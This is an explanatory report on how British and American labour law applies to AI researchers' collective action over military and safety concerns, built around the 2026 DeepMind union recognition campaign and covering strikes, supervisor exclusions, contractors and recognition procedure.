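# Legal protection for collective safety action by AI researchers in the UK and US

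## What are AI researchers asking for, and what would legal protection mean?

Collective safety action is what employees of an AI company do together to change what the company builds, how it tests its systems, or whom it sells them to. So far it has mostly meant open letters, though there is a union drive at one laboratory and some talk of strikes. Neither Britain nor the United States has a labour statute written for it, so researchers rely on general laws written mainly with pay and working conditions in mind. The main ones are the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 (TULRCA) in England, Scotland and Wales, and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) in the American private sector. Courts have rarely had to apply either law to a dispute about weapons contracts or the safety of a model, and the most likely test case is in London.

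### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London and owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its staff had a precedent from 2018, when roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* recounts, and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google kept the contracts, and in February 2025 it removed its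 weapons and surveillance commitment from its website.

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, and one DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in early May that the number of signatories had reached about a thousand. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly. This matters legally because US law does not protect most people with authority over other staff.

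DeepMind's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which organises technology staff through its United Tech and Allied Workers branch, voted by 98% to seek recognition. Recognition is an employer's acceptance that a union bargains for a defined group of its workers. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates the vote to April, while the union's statement puts it in early May. Only existing CWU members voted, although several headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionise. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that the wider staff had not voted. The result shows agreement among members but is little evidence of the majority support that the unions will need.

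By 5 May the CWU and Unite, a large general union, had written to management asking for recognition on behalf of about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. They gave it ten working days to agree or to accept mediated negotiations. On 19 May DeepMind's leadership refused voluntary recognition but offered to keep talking through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A Google spokesperson described the request to Reuters as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday".

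In July Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the Pentagon contract after failing to win safeguards from inside the company (OECD, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

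The talks with the CWU and Unite failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the British tribunal that can compel an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, gives both accounts of the breakdown. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had passed the matter to human resources staff who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to staff on both sides of the question.

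The organisers expect a ballot in the coming months. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), 1,200 people would be able to vote, and two DeepMind employees who back the union told Steinhorn they hope more than half will. Before the ballot, the CAC has to accept the application, and the parties have to agree on exactly which staff are in the group. If they can't agree, the CAC decides.

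The workers' demands, of which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* gives the fullest list, are these:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and by the US military;
- restoration of the abandoned commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

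Supporters have described the last two in more detail. One researcher told Nolan that the aim was a role in ethics review, in deployment decisions or on Alphabet's board. Those who spoke to Steinhorn want the right of refusal written into a collective agreement, chiefly for technology that lets militaries automate killing. The list does not include pay, hours or holidays, the subjects that compulsory recognition covers in Britain, and Google now argues that the law limits bargaining to those subjects.

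The same unions, Unite and the CWU, had already applied to the CAC about Google UK Limited. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), a page published on 21 November 2025, lists a document on that application's progress but no decision. The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. It is unclear whether the unions withdrew the application or the CAC turned it down.

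That application probably grew out of an earlier, more conventional campaign. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and discontent with pay, performance reviews and grievance procedures. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which any Google employee in the UK could sign, asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Neither document mentions weapons or ethics. The outcome of the 2025 case could still matter, because once the CAC accepts an application, the same unions must wait three years before applying again for substantially the same group of workers. But if the earlier application covered all of Google UK, which has about 7,000 employees, a group confined to DeepMind would probably count as different.

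### Acas, the CAC and the NLRB

Acas (the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service) helps employers and unions reach agreements, but as a conciliator it cannot force one on either side. According to Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, Google's offer in May opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the parties could extend. The unions submitted their application nearly six months after that offer.

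The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can impose a result. It first decides whether an application may proceed. The employer and the union then try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers for whom the union would bargain, and the CAC decides if they cannot. Next, the CAC either holds a ballot or, if the union can prove that most of the group are already members, may declare the union recognised without one. If the union is recognised, the two sides try to agree on a method of bargaining, and the CAC again decides if they cannot. The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records 76 recognition applications in the year to March 2026, up from 63. That year, 16 unions won recognition without a ballot, 11 cases went to a ballot, and 19 ended in voluntary agreements. Applying to the CAC therefore often leads to a negotiated agreement. Changes in force since April 2026 have lowered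 the support that a union must show.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) runs union elections and certifies the winners. It has wider powers than the CAC because it also decides whether an employer has broken the NLRA by punishing workers who act together or by refusing to bargain. In Britain, a worker who alleges punishment goes to an employment tribunal, and an employer who wants to stop a strike goes to the ordinary courts.

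In November 2023 an NLRB regional director certified a union for a group of remote workers employed through the contractor Accenture Flex on Google's content operation. On 8 April 2026, more than two years later, the Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of those workers and ordered it to bargain with their union. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, reported that Google planned to appeal, and that it did not object to the workers unionising but denied being their employer.

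Americans can also act together without going through the NLRB. The Alphabet Workers Union began in 2021 as what its organisers called a "solidarity union". Good Morning America reported that it had sought neither a contract with Google nor the NLRB's involvement. Such a group cannot oblige the company to negotiate, but the NLRA still protects its members when they act together over their working conditions.

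### Four kinds of action

People who sign a joint letter or demand keep working, as the signers of the 2026 Google letter did after asking the company to reject all classified work. The legal issue is whether the employer may punish them for what they said together. The NLRA protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, so an American case depends largely on whether the letter concerns the signers' interests as employees. British protection mostly covers union membership and union activities, so a letter organised through the CWU is safer than the same letter circulated informally. The employment contract can be a further obstacle. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over its military contracts, disclosed a clause that permanently barred staff from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend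 it.

Refusing to work on one project is riskier. If an engineer in Britain declines to adapt Gemini for a classified military network but offers to work on anything else, the refusal is likely to be a breach of contract, because employees must normally obey lawful and reasonable instructions and there is no general exception for moral objections. The DeepMind staff want to change that with a moral refusal clause, which would let a worker decline such a project without penalty. American employers can usually dismiss someone who hasn't breached their contract.

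A group may also refuse some duties while carrying on with the rest. DeepMind staff around the world were considering such a "research strike" in May 2026, which Computer Weekly describes as abstaining from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. British law calls this action short of a strike, and a union can organise it lawfully after a ballot. American law calls it a partial strike and generally does not protect it, on the reasoning that employees may not draw their pay while choosing which parts of the job to do. Researchers in California would therefore be much easier to dismiss for joining a research strike than their colleagues in London.

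In a full strike, the group stops work and gives up its pay. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes", but she added that nobody was close to striking. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, which supports her view. Other Google employees have told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry have weakened their bargaining power since 2018, which is one reason they are looking to a union.

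Resignation needs little legal protection, since an employee who gives proper notice may leave for any reason. A researcher who quit over the Pentagon deal argued in Transformer that people who sign a pledge against autonomous weapons, then stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to a military, teach everyone to discount their next pledge. But anyone who leaves can no longer refuse the work from inside, and employment law mostly concerns people who stay.

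Any of these refusals can involve dangerous work or safety work, with opposite effects. A team that declines to train a more capable model slows the work it objects to. If the people who test that model for dangerous behaviour stop work instead, the company may release it untested, putting the public at risk. The organisers' definition of a research strike focuses on product improvements, so most testing and monitoring would continue. But the two kinds of work overlap in practice. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and easier to sell.

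The difference also has some legal consequences. Under section 240 of TULRCA, it is a crime to break an employment contract "wilfully and maliciously" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that the probable result is danger to life, serious injury or serious damage to valuable property. These conditions are narrow. An engineer who declined to write a new feature would not come close to meeting them, but people who walked out of a control room might. In the United States, strikers must take reasonable precautions against imminent harm to the employer's property from a sudden stoppage. The Supreme Court applied this rule against a union of concrete drivers in *Glacier Northwest* in 2023. Staff who monitor a deployed model for attacks or misuse would be wise to hand over their work before stopping.

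### What "protected" can mean

Legal protection means different things in the two countries because their default rules on dismissal differ. Employment in every US state except Montana is at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids it. California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has this rule in its Labor Code. If one of these companies dismisses a researcher for objecting to a contract, the researcher therefore has to find a specific law that the dismissal broke. For a group, that law is usually the NLRA. British employees have a general right not to be unfairly dismissed, but it currently begins, in most cases, only after two years in the job. This period falls to six months on 1 January 2027.

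British statutes do not set out a positive right to strike. A worker who strikes breaks the employment contract, and a union that calls the strike commits a civil wrong by inducing the breach. Without immunity, the union could be sued for damages or ordered by a court to stop the strike. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, the House of Lords allowed a railway company to sue a union over a strike. Parliament responded in 1906 by giving unions immunity from such claims, which is now in section 219 of TULRCA. If the CWU called out 300 Gemini researchers, each would still be in breach of contract, and Google could withhold their pay. But Google could not sue the union for inducing the breaches, provided that the union had followed the rules on ballots and notice and that the strike furthered a trade dispute, meaning a dispute with the researchers' own employer that is mainly about employment matters.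 A strike aimed purely at the Pentagon contract might not qualify as a trade dispute, in which case the union would lose its immunity. In either case, no court may order the researchers back to work.

Against this background a researcher who asks "am I protected?" may be asking about any of four things.

Under British law, dismissing an employee for joining a lawful, union-backed strike is generally unfair, regardless of length of service. In the US, the NLRA forbids employers to dismiss employees for protected concerted activity, but they may hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over economic demands. Replaced strikers must then wait for a vacancy before returning to work.

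British law calls penalties short of dismissal "detriments". For an AI researcher, the serious ones might be a missed promotion, a smaller grant of shares, or the loss of computing power needed to run experiments. In the US, the NLRA covers such reprisals as well as dismissal. Britain long protected lawful strikers from dismissal but not from milder punishment. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Mercer* that this gap was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains Parliament's remedy.

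**Lawsuits against the union.** The British immunity protects against these. In the United States, the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stops federal courts from issuing most orders against strikes, and the NLRA displaces many claims under state law.

**A duty to bargain** obliges the employer to negotiate with the union. It arises only once the union has won recognition in Britain or, in most cases, certification in the United States. The employer does not have to agree to anything, so even under this duty Google could lawfully reject an ethics oversight body after negotiating.

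A researcher can have some of these protections without the others. For example, DeepMind currently has no duty to bargain with the CWU, but its London staff are protected from their first day in the job against dismissal and lesser penalties for recruiting colleagues to the union outside working hours.

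## Which researchers do the laws cover, and which supervisors are left out?

Almost everyone who works for an AI laboratory in Britain is covered by TULRCA, from a newly hired engineer to a vice president. The NLRA covers fewer people. It gives rights to "employees", and Congress excluded supervisors from that category in 1947, a few months after the Supreme Court upheld the right of foremen at the Packard car company to unionise. The Court has since held that managerial employees are also excluded, and the NLRB keeps some confidential staff out of bargaining units. A Google director who signed the 2026 letter against the Pentagon deal therefore has much weaker legal protection in California than in London.

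### Supervisors under the NLRA

Section 2(11) of the NLRA, which the US government's publishing site govinfo reproduces, lists twelve powers. A supervisor is someone with authority, in the employer's interest, to do any of these things to other employees:

- hire, promote, transfer or recall them;
- discipline, suspend, lay off or discharge them;
- reward them;
- assign them, or "responsibly to direct them";
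- adjust their grievances.

Authority to recommend one of these steps also counts, if the recommendation is effective. Either way, the person must use independent judgement, so routine or clerical decisions do not qualify. Having one of these powers is enough, and a job title does not decide the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act* (2012). At OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, people with very different responsibilities share the title "member of technical staff". An employer that wants to exclude one of them as a supervisor must prove that the person is one.

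Most disputes concern the powers to assign and responsibly to direct, because technical staff often guide colleagues they cannot hire or fire. In *Kentucky River* (2001) the Supreme Court considered nurses at a residential care home who directed less skilled aides. The NLRB had treated the nurses as employees because it distinguished ordinary professional judgement from a supervisor's independent judgement. The Court rejected that distinction by five votes to four. According to a summary by Littler (2006), an American law firm that represents employers, the test is how much discretion a person has, whether professional, technical or of any other kind. This makes senior researchers more likely to count as supervisors, since nearly all the direction they give to junior colleagues rests on technical expertise.

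The NLRB's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), a decision about Michigan hospital nurses, gave new definitions of three terms in the test for supervisor status. To assign is to give an employee a place, a time or significant overall duties. Littler's *NLRB Clarifies and Expands Key Aspects Supervisory Status Test* notes that a one-off instruction to do a single task does not count. Responsible direction requires authority to direct and correct the work, and Mondaq's *Your Employees May Qualify for Supervisory Status Under the NLRA* explains that the person must also face possible adverse consequences if the others do the work badly. Independent judgement means forming an opinion by comparing information, free of other people's control, so someone who only applies detailed company instructions is not using it.

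The Board also looks for a regular pattern of supervision that takes up at least 10 to 15% of working hours, so a person who supervises only now and then remains an employee. In *Oakwood*, the twelve permanent charge nurses, who ran their shifts, were supervisors, but nurses who took the role in rotation were not, according to Traditional Labor Law's *NLRB Issues Long-Awaited Decision Interpreting Section 2(11)* (2006). The Board applied the same definitions in *Croft Metals*, where it found that "leads" at a manufacturing plant were employees, and in *Golden Crest*, where it found the same for charge nurses at a nursing home. Littler explains that the nursing-home nurses mostly made requests that the aides could decline, and gave orders only when their own superiors told them to.

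Two of the five Board members dissented in part in *Oakwood*, warning that the majority was creating a class of workers with neither the powers of management nor the rights of employees. The RESPECT Act, a bill in Congress, would have narrowed the definition of supervisor, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it did not become law.

A supervisor may join a union, but the employer may generally dismiss them for it. The leading case is *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982). Until then, the NLRB had sometimes ordered employers to reinstate supervisors they had dismissed as part of a wider campaign against a union. In *Parker-Robb* it decided that the fear such a dismissal spreads among employees was not enough to make it unlawful. An employer still may not dismiss a supervisor for giving evidence to the NLRB, refusing to break the NLRA, or failing to stop employees from unionising.

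Suppose Google tells a research director in California to find out who organised a letter about the Pentagon contract and to lower their performance ratings. If the letter is protected concerted activity, the NLRA protects her refusal to do so. But if Google dismisses her for signing the letter herself, she usually has no claim under the Act. The employees who signed it with her keep whatever protection they had.

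A supervisor's support may even hurt a union. In *Harborside Healthcare* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board held that it can set aside an election because a pro-union supervisor pressured employees. American organisers therefore have good reason to work out who the supervisors are before asking anyone to collect signatures.

### Managerial and confidential employees

The NLRA does not mention managerial employees, but the Supreme Court inferred their exclusion in *Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about staff who bought parts for a manufacturer. The NLRB had wanted to exclude only those managers whose union membership would conflict with their work on labour relations. The Court voted five to four to exclude everyone who formulates and carries out management policy with real discretion. The NLRB then reconsidered the buyers and found they had too little discretion to count as managerial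 employees.

In *Yeshiva* (1980) the Court applied this exclusion to professionals. It held, again by five to four, that professors at Yeshiva University, a private university in New York, were managerial employees because they effectively decided which courses it offered, how those courses were taught and which students it admitted. The Board had argued that professors exercise their own professional judgement and do not carry out the administration's wishes. The majority answered that, at a university run this way, the faculty's professional interests could not be separated from the institution's.

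*Yeshiva* also contains the best argument that most AI researchers are covered. The Court accepted that professionals remain employees if their decisions are a routine part of the projects assigned to them. It said, for example, that engineers and architects who lead project teams may plan the work and evaluate their colleagues without becoming managers.

Everyone at a frontier laboratory handles secrets, but the exclusion for confidential employees is narrow. In the leading case, *Hendricks County* (1981), an electricity cooperative dismissed Mary Weatherman, secretary to its head, after she signed a petition to reinstate a colleague who had lost an arm at work. The cooperative argued that the Act did not cover her because she had access to confidential business information. The Supreme Court sided with Weatherman by five to four and approved the Board's "labor nexus" test, which mainly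 excludes people who assist, in a confidential capacity, the managers who set labour relations policy. The test does not exclude an engineer with access to unreleased model weights or the terms of a classified contract, but it probably excludes an assistant who prepares Google's position for talks with a union.

### Four people at an American laboratory

A research scientist who designs her own experiments and has nobody reporting to her is an employee under the NLRA. The Act expressly covers professionals, and choosing how to run an experiment is part of the ordinary work of her profession. The NLRB's docket for *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* (2026), a case about the charity that runs Wikipedia, describes a bargaining unit that includes research scientists, senior research scientists, principal software engineers and a "Lead Product Manager - AI", and excludes supervisors and confidential employees.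 Of 213 eligible staff, 158 voted for the union and 14 against. The foundation and the union had agreed on who could vote, so the Board did not have to rule on any of these jobs.

A technical lead's status is harder to determine. She might run a team of six that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If she asks a colleague to rerun a failed test, that is a one-off instruction. If she weighs each person's skills and decides who will spend the next three months on cyberattack tests and who on biological weapons, she is probably assigning "significant overall duties" with independent judgement. Her status would depend on whether the decision is really hers. At a laboratory where researchers choose their own projects, or where a director settles the plan, she would have a good case for employee status. The cases on factory leads and rotating nurses also help her, especially if the team takes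 turns at leading.

A manager who rates staff has some argument that she is not a supervisor, because evaluating people is not among the twelve powers. A rating matters only if it leads to one of them, as when a score determines a bonus and nobody more senior independently reviews it. Many technology companies have a panel of managers compare and adjust the ratings, and a union could argue that the individual manager only gives an opinion and the panel decides. But such a manager usually also chooses new staff or starts disciplinary action, and either power is enough to make her a supervisor, so she should assume that the NLRA does not protect her.

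The fourth person sits on the committee that decides whether a new model is safe to release. If she has no staff, the supervisor test does not affect her, but the company could still call her managerial. Its argument is strong if she votes on whether to launch a model or hold it back until its safeguards improve, because that decision is policy about the company's main product. If she presents test results and leaves before the vote, she is doing ordinary professional work. Her status is less clear if the committee only makes recommendations. When university professors claim employee status, the Board asks whether the administration almost always follows the faculty's recommendations, and it would probably ask the same about the committee's.

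### Would a seat on an ethics body cost a researcher her protection?

In the United States, if an independent ethics oversight body like the one DeepMind staff demand could veto a laboratory's military contracts, its members would be making company policy. Any employee among them would risk being classed as managerial and losing legal protection. An advisory body that management often overrules would carry much less risk, but it would also be less useful to the campaign.

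In *College of Osteopathic Medicine and Surgery* (1982), the Board found that faculty members were managerial employees even though they had gained their authority through collective bargaining. A union that negotiated a powerful ethics body could therefore cause some of its own members to lose the Act's coverage.

A union nominee who sits on a committee to press the staff's objections can reasonably argue that *Yeshiva* does not exclude them, because it excludes people who are aligned with management and the nominee is there to oppose management when necessary. A researcher who joins as an impartial expert would find this harder to argue, because the professors at Yeshiva relied on their independent judgement and lost. The argument would also be weaker if the committee normally worked by consensus with executives.

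How many researchers would be excluded depends on how the body is designed. If three researchers in a laboratory of 2,000 hold seats, the company could plausibly exclude those three. If all researchers elected the body and it governed in their name, the company might argue that they were all managerial employees, as whole university faculties can be. The simplest protection is to fill the seats with outsiders, which would also fit the demand for independence. A separate American rule against employer-dominated labour organisations limits what a company may do with a committee of its own employees.

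### Directing AI agents

Under section 2(11), a supervisor must have authority over "other employees", and a software agent is not an employee. An engineer who gives tasks to AI agents, checks their output and stops the ones that fail does much of a supervisor's work, but on this wording she does not become a supervisor however many agents she runs. A technical lead who used to assign work to five junior engineers might even regain the Act's protection if the company moved that work to agents.

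Suppose an engineer sets up an agent that distributes tasks among her human colleagues. If she decides who should get which tasks and uses the agent to carry out her decisions, she is assigning employees. If she only installs the company's allocation rules, she is not exercising independent judgement. The time condition could matter too, since a few hours of configuration a year would be well short of 10% of her work.

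An employer might do better to argue that she is managerial, because that exclusion does not depend on authority over people. The argument would be strongest if she could commit large sums of the company's money to computing, or change a public product through her agents without anyone's approval. An engineer who uses agents to complete an assigned project could respond by citing the passage in *Yeshiva* on routine professional duties. How much work the agents do for her should make no difference.

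### The British definition of "worker"

Section 296 of TULRCA defines a worker as someone who works, normally works or seeks to work under a contract of employment, or under any other contract to do work personally for someone who is not their professional client. The definition has no exception for supervisors, managers or confidential staff. The four people described above and the director who signed the letter would all be workers in London, even with a seat on a powerful ethics body.

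Under TULRCA, only employees, meaning people with a contract of employment, can claim unfair dismissal. Other workers can claim for detriment if the company ends their contract because of their union membership. This distinction matters for freelance researchers but hardly at all for managers, who are nearly always employees.

British managers can still end up outside the bargaining unit. When the employer and the union cannot agree on the unit, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) asks whether the union's proposed unit is compatible with effective management. Employers often argue that managers would have a conflict of interest, because they would help set the pay of people in their own unit.

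The news company Politico made this argument about six editors in London, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026) rejected it. The editors interviewed applicants, graded their reporters from 1 to 5 each year and could start performance procedures, but senior managers decided how the grades affected pay. The panel had no objection in principle to putting managers in the same unit as the people who report to them, and it included first-line managers but left out those above them. In the United States, Politico's agreement with its union excludes all managers and supervisors. The British panel knew this but did not consider it a reason to do the same. Two weeks later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) gave the journalists' union recognition without a ballot.

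The CAC has excluded some other managers. In a 2023 Business Insider case described in the Politico decision, it excluded editors and producers who had substantial influence over their teams' pay and whose own pay depended on their teams' performance. In a 2024 Press Association case, it excluded both managers and their deputies, who helped them divide up a pot of money for pay rises. The test therefore depends more on a manager's role in collective pay decisions than on their rank.

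In its *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) on Sapphire Technologies, a Glasgow cybersecurity company, the Central Arbitration Committee approved a CWU bargaining unit that included a security engineering manager but left out heads of service. Employers and unions can also agree to a narrower unit. The Committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) on Telent, which maintains communication equipment for London's transport system, records a compromise that included team leaders only if they did not manage people.

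In the Arriva case, the rail union RMT asked for a unit of "All Controllers, Co-ordinators and Supervisors" in one division of the transport company. A check found that 9 of the 19 workers belonged to the union, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) let the application proceed. The panel decided only whether the union had enough members, not whether the unit was appropriate. But the supervisors' status did not block the application, whereas the NLRB could not order an American employer to bargain with a group of statutory supervisors. British managers sometimes win recognition too. GMB's *Asda managers score historic recognition win* (2025) describes a vote by almost 1,000 distribution staff at the supermarket chain, including shift and department managers.

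The autumn 2026 dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation is closer to DeepMind's situation, because the same union, the CWU, is bringing the case for technical and professional staff. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives the union's account. On 24 June the CWU asked for recognition for all of the foundation's staff in Britain. Safeguard Global, which formally employs them on the foundation's behalf, proposed in August to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources associates. The union's members opposed the change when consulted. According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the employer's side also wanted to exclude people with access to confidential information.

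The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November, but no report of the result seems to have appeared by early December. The Politico decision favours the union on first-line managers. Human resources staff are more at risk of exclusion, because they may handle the employer's side of pay negotiations. The foundation accepted a unit in the United States that includes "Legal Counsel", but its staff in Britain have had to argue for lawyers to be included.

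If Google challenged the proposed unit at DeepMind, the research scientist and the technical lead would almost certainly stay in it. The manager who rates staff would stay in if others used the ratings to set pay, as at Politico. Google might argue that the member of the release committee should be excluded for having access to confidential strategy, but the CAC rejected a similar argument from Politico because the company gave no specific examples. Knowledge of an unreleased model also has little to do with bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Even a manager excluded on this ground would still be a worker, free to join the CWU and take part in its lawful activities.

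### Contractors

AI laboratories rely on outside staff to label data, write test questions and try to provoke models into dangerous answers. In Britain, a freelance tester can legally be a worker if she has agreed to do the job personally, but she may not qualify if her contract lets her send someone else. In the Deliveroo case, the Central Arbitration Committee found that the company's delivery riders were not workers because they had a genuine right to send a substitute, and the Supreme Court upheld the outcome in 2023.

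Independent consultants may also fall within the exception for professional clients. Thompsons' *R v Central Arbitration Committee ex parte British Broadcasting Corporation* describes a dispute over freelance wildlife camera operators. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) had found that they were workers, though not BBC staff. The BBC challenged that finding, and the High Court held that the CAC had read the word "professional" too narrowly. An AI safety consultant with several clients and her own way of working would run a similar risk of not counting as a worker.

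Staff of an outside company face a different obstacle. A union of security guards at the University of London sought recognition from the university, although a contractor employed them. *CAC rejects claim that contract workers are entitled to bargain collectively*, in theHRDIRECTOR, explains that the CAC refused because the guards had no contract with the university, whether or not the university in effect decided their conditions. Data labellers whom an agency supplies to DeepMind could therefore seek recognition from the agency, but not from DeepMind. The same reasoning explains why the Wikimedia union negotiates with Safeguard Global.

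American law also excludes independent contractors, and the Board decides who they are by looking at the whole relationship, including how much control the company has over the work. But an outside company's employees can sometimes get the client treated as their joint employer, as the Google staff hired through Accenture Flex did in April 2026. This route is slow because an employer cannot appeal directly against a union's certification, so Google refused to bargain to bring the issue before a court (Weykamp, 2026, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*). Google also told the Board that it had stopped setting standards for those workers' wages and benefits, which had been an important part of the case against it, but the Board refused to reopen the issue. A company that expects such a claim can avoid setting those standards from the start.

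### Academics and government researchers

An academic in Britain is a worker of her university, and also of DeepMind if she has a part-time contract there. If she only collaborates with DeepMind on a paper, the company is not her employer, so the CWU cannot bargain with it on her behalf, and she cannot lawfully join a strike by its staff as if she were one of them.

Under *Yeshiva*, the NLRA covers professors at private American universities unless they have enough power over how the institution runs. In *Columbia University* (2016), the NLRB held that graduate students who work as research or teaching assistants are employees, so the Act covers them too. Public universities fall outside the NLRA, so a machine learning professor at the University of California depends on state law.

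The British definition of worker includes civil servants but not members of the armed forces. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can therefore join unions and strike. To safeguard national security, however, ministers can issue a certificate that excludes particular jobs from TULRCA. The government banned national unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from 1984 to 1997. A minister who wanted to treat some model testing as intelligence work could cite that ban as a precedent.

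Federal researchers in the United States have far fewer rights. The NLRA's definition of an employer (available on govinfo) excludes the federal government, so the Act does not cover staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. A separate statute bars federal employees from striking. Those who strike are disqualified from holding their jobs and commit a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking in 1981. Many federal employees have the right to unionise, but in March 2025 President Trump ordered that right removed at numerous agencies on national security grounds, and unions challenged the order in court.

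Researchers employed by private contractors come under the NLRA even when the government funds their work. Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore in California, and some of the scientists they employ work on nuclear weapons.

### Researchers in different countries

When researchers in several countries sign the same letter, each depends mainly on the law of the place where they work. The NLRA applies to workplaces in the United States, whatever the researcher's nationality, so it would cover a British engineer at Google's California headquarters but not an American engineer in London. The American Wikimedia unit excludes all staff based abroad for this reason. Employees can lose this protection even on short trips. In *Asplundh* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the NLRA did not protect American employees whose company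 had sent them to work temporarily in Canada.

TULRCA's recognition rules apply to Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has its own legislation. The rules can also cover people who work abroad. In *Netjets* (2012) the High Court allowed a union to seek recognition for pilots, many of whom lived elsewhere in Europe, because their employment had a strong enough connection with Britain. A DeepMind researcher who lives in Paris, reports to managers in London and has an English contract could make the same argument. One who works permanently in DeepMind's Paris office for a French company in the group would have to rely on French law.

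## How can researchers make a laboratory recognise their union?

A laboratory can recognise a union at any time without a vote. If it refuses, staff in Britain or the United States can compel it by showing that most of them, or most of those who vote, want the union. British unions begin by proving how many members they have, while American unions begin by collecting signatures. The American process can reach a vote sooner, but an American employer that loses the vote has far more room to delay afterwards than a British one.

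### The request and the application in Britain

Schedule A1 to TULRCA sets out the British procedure, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed in two stages, on 6 April and 30 October 2026. The CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, covers applications that arrive on or after 30 October, including the one about DeepMind.

The union first writes to the employer, identifying the group it wants to represent and stating that the request is made under Schedule A1. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it refuses outright or doesn't reply, the union can apply to the CAC immediately. If it declines but offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days to do so, which they can agree to extend. If the employer proposes bringing in Acas and the union rejects this or doesn't answer within ten working days, the union cannot take its request to the CAC.

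The CWU and Unite therefore had good reason to accept Google's offer of talks through Acas. If Google received their letter on 5 May, it replied on the last day allowed, 19 May, and the unions could have applied from 18 June. They applied on 12 November, after rules more favourable to them had come into force.

Once an application arrives, the employer has five working days to send the CAC the name, date of birth and job category of everyone in the proposed group. The CAC compares this list with the union's list of members and shows neither side the other's names, so Google would not learn from the check which researchers had joined. If an employer withholds its list, the CAC can order it to produce the list, and may declare the union recognised if the employer disobeys.

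A panel of three then has ten working days, which it can extend, to decide whether the application qualifies. The employer must have at least 21 workers, including those of associated companies. The procedure therefore doesn't cover an independent AI safety group with 15 staff in London. It may not cover a small London office of an American laboratory either, because a foreign parent company's staff count only if they ordinarily work in Britain.

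At least 10% of the proposed group must belong to the union, which for 1,200 people means 120 members. The CWU and Unite can add their members together, but they must show that they will cooperate and, if Google wishes, negotiate jointly. Until April 2026 a union also had to persuade the CAC that a majority would probably favour recognition, so Unite asked Google UK staff to sign its petition. Organisers no longer need such signatures, but a petition is still a good way to find out whether they would win a recognition ballot.

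The CAC must also reject an application if the employer already recognises another union for even one person in the group. Google could therefore block the CWU and Unite by recognising Prospect for some of the same researchers before the CAC accepts their application. The 2025 Act guards against last-minute deals only with unions that are not independent of the employer, and Prospect is independent. Google has given no sign of planning this, and all three unions belong to the Trades Union Congress, which has rules to stop its members from competing in this way.

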